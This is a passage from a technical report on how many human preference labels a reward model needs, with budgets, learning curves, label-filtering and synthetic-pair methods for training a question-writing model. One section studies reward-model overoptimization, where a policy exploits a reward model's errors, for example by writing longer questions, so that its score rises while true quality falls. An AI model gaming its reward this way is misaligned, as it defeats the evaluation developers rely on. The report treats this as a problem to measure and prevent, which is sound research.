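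| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million comparisons | Public datasets, checked mostly by models |

Adding more pairs does not always improve a reward model. In the Skywork team's own tests, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data brought no improvement. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

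### How accuracy grows with more labels

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 labels therefore raised accuracy by a little over three points, and quadrupling the model's size would have raised it slightly more. So for a team that already has several thousand labels, trying a bigger base model is likely to be cheaper than collecting more labels.

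Gao and colleagues looked at smaller datasets. They had a 6-billion-parameter reward model label pairs of outputs in place of annotators, then trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same result as one, but four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement.

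The 2,000 figure may not hold elsewhere. Larger reward models needed almost as many examples to pass that threshold, but Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup. Their labels also contained no random errors, so the threshold might have been higher with human labels.

A simple criterion needs fewer labels than a complicated one. For cheerful or vivid stories, Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 labels worked about as well as 10,000 or 20,000, and that results got worse below 5,000. For summaries, more labels did not consistently improve results. People preferred the 60,000-label model to the 15,000-label model on 79% of Reddit posts but only 47% of news articles. They preferred it to the 30,000-label model on 40% of posts and 62% of articles.

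One likely reason is that the annotators rewarded copying, because a copied sentence is easy to check for accuracy. The 60,000-label model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, and annotators preferred its summaries to ones people had written. More labels from the same annotators would probably have reinforced the copying, so a project with disappointing results should read some of its labels before buying more.

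*ResponseRank* plots a reward model's score against the amount of training data for MultiPref, a dataset of a more affordable size. An ordinary reward model scored 33.2% with 10% of the training data, 46.2% with half and 51.6% with 80%, then gained only one more point from the rest. Scores at each size varied by several points between training runs, so a single run could easily have produced a misleadingly flat or steep curve.

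Aouad and colleagues measured something closer to what a developer wants, which is how good the selected outputs are. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each for best-of-n with up to 8,192 outputs per prompt, and recorded the best result it reached on the original 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores. The gain over a random output closely followed a formula:

best gain ≈ a + b√(ln M)

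M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Because this function flattens gradually, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons gives about 87% as much improvement as going from 600 to 6,000, although it takes ten times as many new labels. More data never becomes useless, but each improvement needs far more new labels than the last. The plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape matters less than the fact that a straight line fitted badly.

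The lower end of this curve is a poor guide for a small annotation project. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their 600-comparison dataset covered only two prompts. Because they enlarged the dataset only by adding prompts, their results can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts. A team that labels one pair for each of 600 papers would have much more varied data and might do considerably better.

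At the other extreme, the WorldPM team trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on all 15 million pairs. The models kept improving at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, and the largest one also improved on questions with known correct answers. But they did not steadily improve at predicting subjective preferences, such as which chatbot response a user would choose. Style was part of the reason, because the model came to rely less on length while some judges still favored longer answers. Whether a question is worth asking is closer to a subjective preference than to a mathematics problem, so huge amounts of loosely related data may not help much.

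### Have newer language models lowered the number?

Written criteria probably reduce the number of labelled examples a reward model needs, but the evidence is indirect. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria for comparing two responses, and a second model, the judge, uses the list to choose between them. The criteria writer scored 85.6 after training on 1,000 samples and 86.0 after 12,000. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 samples, then levelled off, even when trained on 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes this to the explicit criteria, which leave the judge less to work out from examples. IntelliReward also had written criteria, which may be part of why it learned anything from a few hundred judgements.

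WorldPM tested whether earlier training on forum votes could make up for a shortage of labels. It compared 72-billion-parameter reward models trained on each of three preference datasets, with and without the forum training, by how often they predicted the choices of real chatbot users.

| Preference data | Without forum training | With forum training |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% |
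| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1% | 68.9% |

With forum training, 7,000 pairs worked better than 100,000 pairs without it. The first column is also a rough learning curve for a strong base model. Increasing the data from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs added only 3.4 points, or about half a point per doubling. However, the datasets also differ in content and in who labelled them (humans rated HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

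These results don't isolate the effect of the base model, because *CDRRM* changed the method as well as the model, and IntelliReward was fitted to three yes/no criteria, an easier task than predicting general preferences. A direct test would train an old and a new model on the same few hundred human labels and compare them on the same test set. It is reasonable to expect a modern model to learn something from fewer than 2,000 labels, but developers should check this on their own task.

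### Why some projects need more labels

Expanding a reward model's scope from reviewers' questions at one machine learning conference to questions across all of science may not require many extra labels. The WorldPM team's reward model scored 83.3% on the chatbot benchmark RewardBench when trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board, compared with 84.4% when trained on the whole site. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained on Reddit summaries, agreed with annotators on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, nearly as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%).

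In both cases the standard of quality stayed roughly the same while the subject changed. A reward model trained on reviewers' questions about biology might therefore work for reviewers' questions about physics, though not for exam questions.

Subtle criteria also take more labels because a reward model learns the easy patterns first. In WorldPM's forum data, the better answer was usually the longer one. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer was better, but on only 57% of pairs where the shorter answer was better. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A small dataset of questions carries the same risk. If annotators mostly prefer long questions that cite a section number, a reward model may learn to score questions by length and section numbers well before it learns whether a question makes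 sense, and its overall accuracy could still look respectable.

Noisy labels raise the number further. At least some annotators clearly disagreed about the better response for 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, according to *Diverging Preferences*, which left out cases where the annotators saw at most a slight difference. If annotators choose the wrong question at random with probability e, a standard result from learning theory says that the number of labels needed grows by roughly:

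1 / (1 − 2e)²

At an error rate of 13%, which corresponds to annotators agreeing 77% of the time, a reward model needs about 1.8 times as many labels as it would with perfect judgement. At 30%, it needs more than six times as many. These figures are a rough guide because real errors cluster on close comparisons, where mistakes do less harm. Aouad and colleagues found the same overall shape of curve with a third of their labels flipped at random, but they suspected that noisy data needs more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

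Spending more time on each label can help more than collecting more labels. In an experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, labels from annotators who saw only a conversation and two responses raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had written guidance for each comparison, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. The equivalent for a reviewer's question would be giving the annotator time to look up the section it cites.

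There is also some evidence that removing bad labels helps. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined five public preference datasets and found that in four of them only 70% to 80% of the labels matched a separate reward model's scores. They selected the best pairs from all five to make a dataset 30% smaller than the strongest original, and training on it produced better chatbots. But they trained the chatbots with DPO, so the result may not carry over to reward models. Also, a label that doesn't match a model's scores isn't necessarily wrong.

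Finally, the number depends on how much the developer plans to optimize the policy against the reward model. Picking the best of four questions requires a much less precise reward model than a long reinforcement learning run, which gives the policy many chances to find the reward model's mistakes. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the useful amount of KL divergence from the starting policy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels would justify up to about 2.3 nats more divergence, which is roughly what best-of-n adds when an already large n is multiplied by ten.

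### How many labels to keep for testing

A small project also needs labels to find out whether its reward model works. If the test questions are independent, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n of them is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this to a measured accuracy of 72%, the same as IntelliReward's.

| Test questions | Margin of error | Likely range |
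|---|---|---|
| 57 | 12 points | 60% to 84% |
| 114 | 8 points | 64% to 80% |
| 300 | 5 points | 67% to 77% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 69% to 75% |

Holding back a fifth of 572 judgements would leave 114 for testing. That is enough to distinguish a useful reward model from random guessing, but not 72% accuracy from 75%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Touvron and colleagues could hold out 1,000 comparisons from every batch because they were collecting over a million. In a project with 600 labels, holding out more to measure accuracy better leaves too few to train as good a reward model.

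The margin of error is wider for the rarer label. If only 28.5% of questions pass a criterion, a test set of 114 contains about 32 that pass. A measured accuracy of 70% on those 32 has a margin of 16 points, so the reward model's true accuracy on passing questions could be anywhere from 54% to 86%. Developers who care about finding good questions should include enough of them in the test set.

Several questions about the same paper provide less information than the same number about different papers. If the PDF software garbled an equation, for example, the reward model may misjudge every question about it. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by:

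1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per paper and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's errors on questions about the same paper. Suppose a test set has ten questions for each of 100 papers, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is then 2.8, so the 1,000 questions are only as informative as about 357 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3 points to nearly 5.

Comparing two reward models on the same test questions is more precise than comparing their results on different questions, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Even so, one model can easily come out ahead by chance. Suppose two models differ on 20 of 114 questions, with one right on 12 and the other right on 8. The first scores 3.5 percentage points higher, but two equally good models would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

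### Finding the number for a new project

No published count fits every project, so developers have to estimate their own needs as they collect labels. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels continuously during training, which complicated the software and let bad labels into training before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting in batches. Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice, retraining after each batch on all the labels collected so far.

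The same approach works on a smaller scale. The team first sets aside some contexts for testing and has at least two annotators judge each question in them, so that it can estimate the noise ceiling. The annotators then label a first batch of perhaps 250 questions, spread over as many contexts as possible. The team trains the reward model on a quarter, half and all of the batch, doubling the labels at each step so that the gains are easy to compare. It repeats each size with several random selections and plots the average test accuracy against the number of labels.

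Suppose the results after four rounds are as follows.

| Training labels | Test accuracy | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | |
| 500 | 65% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 69% | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 71% | 2 points |

The next doubling would take another 2,000 labels and would probably add a point or two of accuracy. At twenty minutes per label, that is about 670 hours of expert time, and the gain would be barely detectable on a test set of 300 questions. The team should stop collecting labels unless a gain that small is worth the time.

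A flat accuracy curve is a reason to stop collecting labels only if the accuracy is already good. If accuracy stays near the score of a judge that always gives the most common answer, the reward model may need more data to get past a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues found, or the annotators may disagree too much for it to learn anything. Rechecking the annotators' agreement and trying a stronger base model both cost less than collecting another thousand labels. If those don't help, the team can double the number of labels once more before rewriting the criteria.

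Higher test accuracy also may not lead to better questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as reward models improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, their results on other tests did not consistently improve. So before deciding it has enough labels, the team should use the reward model to pick the best of several questions for some new contexts, and ask annotators whether they prefer those to questions picked at random. If they do, and the reward model trained on half the labels does just as well, more labels probably aren't worth buying until the policy starts writing different kinds of questions.

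## What does a shortage of labels do to a project, and how can a small supply be stretched?

A reward model trained on too few labels makes more mistakes for the policy to exploit. The resulting damage is also harder to detect, because few labels remain for testing. Researchers have found several ways to use fewer labels, and one team matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the work. But they tested these methods on chatbot responses and summaries, so it isn't clear how much of the savings would apply to generated questions.

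### Why labels for questions are scarce

Comparing two reviewers' questions takes longer than comparing two recipes from a chatbot, because the annotator has to read the paper first. Few people are qualified to do this, as Li and colleagues found when most of their applicants failed a short medical test.

Ordinary conversations can't make up for a shortage of preference labels, because their transcripts supply examples for SFT but no preference pairs. A doctor asks one question at a time, so the transcript doesn't show what the patient would have said to a different question at the same moment. Forum answers can supply pairs, as in the WorldPM data, because several people reply to the same post and readers vote on the replies. Even when several reviewers ask about the same paper, nobody votes on their questions.

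### A sample budget

If an expert paid $100 an hour needs 20 minutes to read a paper and 2 minutes to judge each of four questions about it, the expert's work on that paper takes 28 minutes and costs about $47.

| Purpose | Papers | Annotators per paper | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying out the instructions | 25 | 2 | 23 | $2,300 |
| Training labels (1,000 questions) | 250 | 1 | 117 | $11,700 |
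| Test labels (300 questions) | 75 | 3 | 105 | $10,500 |
| Judging the trained policy's questions | 50 | 2 | 47 | $4,700 |
| Total | 400 | | 292 | $29,200 |

The training labels account for only 40% of the cost. The total is proportional to hourly pay, so it would be about $14,600 for graduate students at $50 an hour and $58,300 for specialist doctors at $200.

Showing four questions per paper saves a lot of money. With one question per paper, the 1,000 training labels would take 367 hours instead of 117. But several questions about one paper carry overlapping information, so there is a limit to how many are worth showing. Survey statisticians have a formula for the cheapest number per context:

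m = √((reading time / judging time) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results for questions about the same context. If ρ is 0.2, the formula gives about six questions per paper. For a forum post that takes one minute to read, it gives one or two. The plan in the table would take 94 hours with such posts, so context length affects the budget more than almost anything else.

### Setting the test labels aside first

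The team should choose the papers for its test set at random before it labels anything else. Any difficult questions it later picks to label should go in the training set, because a test set of difficult questions would understate the reward model's accuracy on ordinary ones.

Accuracy on test labels isn't enough to judge a reward model. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained reward models on different selections from the same chatbot data. The reward models had similar accuracy on test pairs, but a chatbot trained with one of them beat the reference responses 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the chatbot whose reward model had used all the data.

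This is why the budget includes money for judging the trained policy's questions. Four questions on each of 50 papers allow 100 comparisons between the policy before and after training. If training had changed nothing, the trained policy would still win 40 to 60 of them by chance. So a project of this size can detect a large improvement but could easily miss a modest one.

### When the reward model learns to count words

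With few labels, a reward model is more likely to score questions by length, and the policy will then write longer ones. One way to counter this is to show annotators pairs of questions that differ mainly in what they ask. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" and "What make is your wifi card?" are about equally long and polite, so a label on that pair is evidence of which question is more useful. If the first question followed two friendly introductory sentences, the label could just as well reflect friendliness.

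Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned this idea into a score for each pair:

score = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability difference + 1)

The reward gap is how much higher an existing reward model scores one response than the other, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. The probability difference is the difference between the log probabilities that the starting policy gives the two responses. A high score means that two otherwise similar responses clearly differ in quality.

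Huang and Goyal then trained small chatbots with DPO on different kinds of pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model started with a length-corrected win rate of 12.6% on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval. Training on pairs of its own responses raised this to 22.4%, while training on pairs that combined responses from two other models raised it only to 14.1%.

The worst data came from assuming that one of those two models was always better. Training on this data lowered a smaller model's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the chatbots picked up the favored model's style, including its emojis. A team that assumed every human reviewer's question was better than every generated one would run the same risk.

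Across the datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement from training. This supports using similar pairs, but the policy's own responses may also have helped simply because they were its own. Huang and Goyal used labels from a reward model and trained policies directly, so they didn't measure the effect on a reward model trained on human labels. A question-writing team can't compute the reward gap before it has labels, but it can generate eight questions and choose two of similar length and form.

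Limiting what the model can learn may also help. IntelliReward uses a frozen base model, which leaves fewer trainable weights to fit accidental patterns, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether freezing the base reduced the influence of length.

A project can also fine-tune a general reward model on its few labels. In WorldPM, starting from a model trained on forum data added about two points of accuracy with 7,000 pairs. But the general model may bring its own biases. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot trained with labels from a Skywork reward model had a win rate of 55.1% on Arena Hard, which fell to 50.3% after correction for style. With labels from a judge that followed written criteria, the win rate rose from 54.2% to 57.0% after the same correction.

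### Choosing what to label

A random sample contains few unusual contexts. If one paper in fifty is purely theoretical, a random sample of 250 will include about five, too few for a reward model to learn what a good question about a proof looks like. The simplest remedy is to sort the papers by type and take a minimum number from each type.

Active selection uses a model's results to decide what people should label next. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model do most of the labelling and sent people the pairs it had probably got wrong.

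1. A language model labels every pair, following written principles and a few examples.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels and, for each pair, subtracts the loser's score from the winner's.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the other labels, so the team keeps it. A gap near or below zero suggests a mistake, so people label a batch of these pairs. If the gap is strongly negative, the software reverses the label without asking anyone.
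4. The team trains the reward model again on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels. It includes each human label several times and leaves out many of the doubtful machine labels.

After about five rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot responses, and on TL;DR, a similar collection for summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels alone were 74.7% accurate, and human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.6%. On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels alone were 78.8% accurate, and human labels for 7% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy to 88.0%. The improvement per human label was about sixteen times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF and about five times as large on TL;DR.

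Five rounds without human labels raised accuracy by less than one point, so the labels were essential. But adding them wasn't enough by itself. When the team neither repeated human labels nor left out doubtful ones, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

The 6% calls for caution for two reasons. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, so 6% of the full set would be nearly 10,000 human labels, ten times the sample budget. The accuracy also looks surprisingly high, since Hu and colleagues' reward models got only 69% to 71% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which are part of HH-RLHF. The test labels in *RLTHF* may have been more predictable than people's raw choices.

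The method also depends on the first language model's labels roughly matching people's preferences, as they do for chatbot responses. On reviewers' questions, GPT-5 without tuning matched the experts' labels only 53% of the time, so a reward model trained on its labels might treat the experts' judgments as errors. Xu and colleagues check for this by showing people a few of the labels that look most reliable. If people disagree with those, the team should rewrite the instructions before spending more on labels.

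Active selection can miss unusual contexts when the reward model is confident and wrong, so a team should keep part of its budget for contexts chosen by type. Once training has begun, the team can also send cases where the reward model is uncertain to a stronger language model, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They note that ordinary reward models do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. The stronger model costs too much to use for every case.

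### Dealing with wrong labels

Random mistakes do more harm in a small dataset, where they are less likely to cancel out and three careless labels may be the only training data the reward model gets on some kind of question.

Lin and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs most likely to be noisy. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, measured the gap between the scores it gave the two responses in each pair, and discarded the pairs with the smallest gaps. Then they trained a new reward model on the rest and used it to train a chatbot. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' responses with reference responses.

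| Base model | Win rate with all pairs | Best win rate after filtering | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

Random selections of the same size mostly did worse than filtered ones. The table shows only the best of several cut-offs for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Lin and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs made results worse, perhaps because only the most obvious preferences were left.

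This advice is compatible with that of Hu and colleagues, who removed the pairs with the widest gaps, because the two teams filtered at different stages. Hu and colleagues filtered before people did any labelling, when an obvious pair would waste an annotator's time, while Lin and colleagues filtered afterwards, when a wide gap is a sign that the label is reliable. A team can do both, but discarding half of 120,000 pairs leaves 60,000, while discarding half of 600 leaves 300, so a small project would do better to have someone check the doubtful labels than to delete them.

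Having several people label each training pair gives too few labels to measure precisely how people divide on a close one. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring the split on one fairly close pair to within 10 percentage points takes from 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required. At 24 minutes to read a paper and judge two questions, 97 labels for that pair would cost almost $3,900.

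A majority vote of three costs much less but is still an inefficient way to collect training labels. If annotators err independently on 13% of pairs, a voted label is worth about 1.5 single labels under the earlier rule for noisy labels, but it takes three readings. Using those readings to collect single labels on three different papers is worth twice as much.

Extra votes make the test set more reliable, but a third vote is necessary only when the first two annotators disagree. At 77% agreement, that happens on 23% of questions. However, with four questions per paper, about 65% of papers will have at least one disagreement, and the third annotator has to read all of those papers.

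### How overoptimization works

A small, noisy set of labels does the most damage when the team optimizes hard against a reward model trained on it. Gao and colleagues measured this by treating a large reward model's scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a policy against each one, and recorded both scores. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

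One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high, while the large model's score for the chosen answer fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the large model scored slightly above the sponge. So single prompts don't follow the curve neatly, and the large model's scores, which the experiment treated as true, are sometimes odd.

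Averaged over many prompts, the true gain followed two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The example below uses invented values, with α equal to 1 in both columns.

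| | Better reward model (β = 0.2) | Worse reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| Number of questions to choose from at the peak | About 1,400 | 12 |
| True gain at the peak | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| True gain when choosing from 1,400 | 1.25 | 0 |

The question that the worse reward model scores highest out of 1,400 is no better than one chosen at random, even though its score would be much higher.

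Gao and colleagues found that training on more labels raised the true score and reduced overoptimization. But α and β didn't change with the number of labels in a regular enough way to give a formula for the peak. Aouad and colleagues provide one from theory. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. If a fraction p of those is relevant to a new context, the labels can at best help the policy find the best of about 2pM outputs. For outputs whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed:

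σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, and the smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 1,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the second term is about 3.0, so increasing the divergence beyond that can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. A divergence of 3.0 corresponds to choosing the best of about 56 questions. With 10,000 comparisons, the second term is 5.3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 540 questions.

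Nobody knows p for a real project, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to relax a drift limit than for setting the first one. It is also only an upper bound, and the gain that Aouad and colleagues could guarantee depends on a term that grows half as fast with the logarithm of M. They confirmed the predicted effect of M in experiments, but they used labels from a model and did not train a policy.

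Gao and colleagues describe two causes of overoptimization. One is noise in the scores. If the noise varies as much as real quality does, only half of any increase in score is real, but quality still goes up. The other is that the policy starts to write questions outside the range of the reward model's training data. Suppose annotators saw questions of 10 to 40 words and usually preferred the longer ones. The reward model may then give a 150-word question the highest score, though annotators never judged one that long. Gao and colleagues think this second cause explains most of the fall in real quality after its peak.

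Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, and the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well. It also reports that correcting for length didn't fix the decline and may have made it worse.

### When there is no money for new labels

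A team that can't afford labels on the policy's new kinds of question should change the policy less. The usual way is to strengthen the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that this had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, quality was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

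A tight limit also has a drawback. The study of DPO found that policies with less room to change relied more on simple features such as length, so a team that tightens the limit should still check whether its questions are getting longer.

The team can't use the reward score to decide when to stop training early, because the score keeps rising. Instead, they can save the policy at several points during training and have each version write one question about each of the same 50 papers. An annotator who has already read a paper can judge the questions from four versions in 8 extra minutes, so the comparison fits within the sample budget.

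Best-of-n is the most cautious choice because it doesn't change the policy's weights, and the team can lower n at any time. It can still overoptimize, as the sponge example shows. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is wrong for the other. The two methods gave similar results at equal reward-model scores, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a slightly higher peak in true reward. But a team with a few hundred labels is unlikely to get far enough to benefit from that higher peak.

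A team that saves some labels for later in training can estimate the benefit. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gain. The second round adds 0.69βd, and the third and fourth together add the same amount. Gao and colleagues assume, but didn't test, that α and β stay the same in every round.

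A team with a large set of old labels can also fine-tune its reward model on the pairs that resemble its current policy's responses. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training and had the current policy respond to the prompts in an old dataset of about 75,000 pairs. They picked 2,000 pairs containing responses similar to the policy's, fine-tuned the reward model on those, and resumed training. After two rounds, four versions of this method won 53% to 59% of comparisons against ordinary training with 2,000 pairs. Two versions won 55% of comparisons against ordinary training with all 75,000 pairs, and the other two won 41%.

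These results are too mixed to rely on. The policy was GPT-2, a small and old model, and another language model judged the comparisons. The software also matched responses by style, which would be less useful for questions than matching by content. A project with 600 labels also has few old pairs to choose from.

### Turning a few dozen pairs into written criteria

Labels can also be used to write instructions instead of training a reward model. Xie and colleagues had a language model read a preference pair and write criteria that would explain the annotator's choice. For the Ubuntu post, it might write "Prefer a question whose likely answers would all help solve the problem" to explain why the version question beat the one about an exact kernel build. A language model judge then uses those criteria to choose the better output. If it chooses wrongly, the first model revises the criteria,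 up to ten times.

The software processes pairs in batches of ten. After each batch, it keeps the criteria that differ most in meaning and drops near-duplicates. It stops when new criteria add little to the set. For general chatbot data, this took 70 pairs and left about 60 criteria, which the software organized under five headings.

The criteria made Qwen3-8B, a small language model, clearly better at judging chatbot responses. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench 2 (a harder version of RewardBench) and its average across four benchmarks.

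| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without guidance | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| With five example pairs | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| With a prompt written by experts for Arena Hard | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| With criteria from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues emphasize that their judge beat a Skywork reward model of the same size, which was trained on 26 million pairs and scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2. But another Skywork model did considerably better than both. Most of the labels for the 26 million pairs also didn't come from hired annotators, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much human work the method saves.

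The human labels may not have contributed much here, since the average was almost the same, at 84.4%, when Xie and colleagues used pairs scored by GPT-4 instead. The language model may already have learned what people like in general chat and needed only to have it stated explicitly. Language models have learned less about experts' views on reviewers' questions, so experts' labels should matter more, but 70 pairs may then be too few. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that criteria from general chat may miss what matters in specialized fields.

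A large advantage of written criteria for a small project is that people can read them and delete bad ones, such as "Prefer the longer question". This also protects against wrong labels, since the method will produce criteria that justify a careless choice as readily as a good one. The disadvantage is the running cost, because the judge has to process the criteria for every comparison and works best when it is run several times and the results are put to a vote.

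Later work uses such criteria in reinforcement learning. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies them to tasks that combine text and images, giving a fixed positive reward to the output the judge prefers and a fixed negative one to the other. A fixed list of criteria can go out of date as the policy changes, just as a reward model can. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of current responses. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written criteria alone.

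### How much human work each method saved

Not every method that uses data more efficiently reduces the number of labels people have to make.

| Method | Human labelling | What it achieved | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues: people correct a model's labels | 6% to 7% of the dataset | Chatbots and summarizers at least as good as with full human labelling | Chatbot responses, Reddit summaries |
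| Xie and colleagues: written criteria | 70 pairs | 2.8 points higher average accuracy than the same judge without them | General chatbot responses |
| Lin and colleagues: filtering by gap | All pairs, though training used 40% to 60% | Higher win rates than with all pairs | Helpful and harmless chatbot responses |
| Hu and colleagues: filtering before review | About 54,000 pairs reviewed, 30,000 kept | About one point more accuracy than without the review | Chatbot responses |
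| Krishna and Sahoo: reusing old pairs | No new labels, but 75,000 old ones | Mixed results | Chatbot responses |

Only the first two would let a new project use far fewer labels than usual. Written criteria are easier to try, because a team can extract them from its first 70 training pairs and check how often the judge agrees with the reserved test labels. If the judge does as well as the reward model, the team can use it to label more pairs and have experts label only those where the judge and the reward model disagree.

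## Can models produce the comparisons instead of people?

Models can produce tens of thousands of preference pairs, and several teams have used such pairs to train models that write better questions. This works best when someone can say in advance what makes a question worse, such as giving away the answer, or when software can test the quality that matters. There is much less evidence that it works for judgements like whether a reviewer's question is worth asking.

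Researchers call preference pairs synthetic when the labels come from models or rules. A model can deliberately write a bad question to pair with a good one written by a person. It can also rewrite a question to make it better or worse in one respect. Or it can try to answer existing questions, so that its mistakes show which ones are hard.

### Writing bad questions on purpose

*Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (Ashok Kumar and Lan, 2024) studies Socratic questions for student programmers, which should lead the student towards a bug without revealing it. The acceptable questions came from an existing set of conversations about 38 programming problems, which lists several possible instructor questions for each turn. GPT-4 wrote four kinds of invalid question for the same turns.

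In one conversation, a student's function should return the largest numbers in a list, but it misuses a command called pop() and removes the wrong items. An acceptable question is "Could you please explain what line 5 in your code does?" GPT-4 wrote these alternatives, one of them shortened here:

| Kind | What is wrong with it | GPT-4's question |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Draws attention away from the bug | "What happens if you enter an empty list as the input?" |
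| Repeated | The instructor has already asked it | "Do you know what might be the issue?" |
| Direct | Reveals the bug | Should you really be using pop() here? |
| Premature | Suggests a fix before the student has found the bug | "Have you considered using the remove() method instead of pop()?" |

The direct question is a doubtful example, because the student had just said that the problem was with pop().

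GPT-4 then sorted the questions it had written into the four kinds, with two extra categories for good questions and nonsense. It classed 27% as good, though all were meant to be bad, and 1% as nonsense. Ashok Kumar and Lan discarded both groups and paired the remaining questions with the instructors' questions to make 2,500 pairs, which they used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and then DPO.

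The measured gains were small. When the model wrote five questions per turn, DPO raised its ROUGE-L score from 17.1 to 18.3. When it wrote one, the score fell from 17.2 to 17.1. Scores on a metric that compares meanings rose in both cases, by 0.9 and 3.5 points respectively. There was no systematic human evaluation, and ROUGE-L is a poor substitute here. In the study that supplied the conversations, people thought the best questions came from GPT models prompted to reason step by step, but those questions had the lowest ROUGE-L scores.

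Another problem is that an instructor wrote the winning question in every pair and GPT-4 wrote the losing one. The model could learn just to sound like an instructor, much as Huang and Goyal's chatbots picked up their favored model's style. That would also increase the overlap between its questions and the instructors'.

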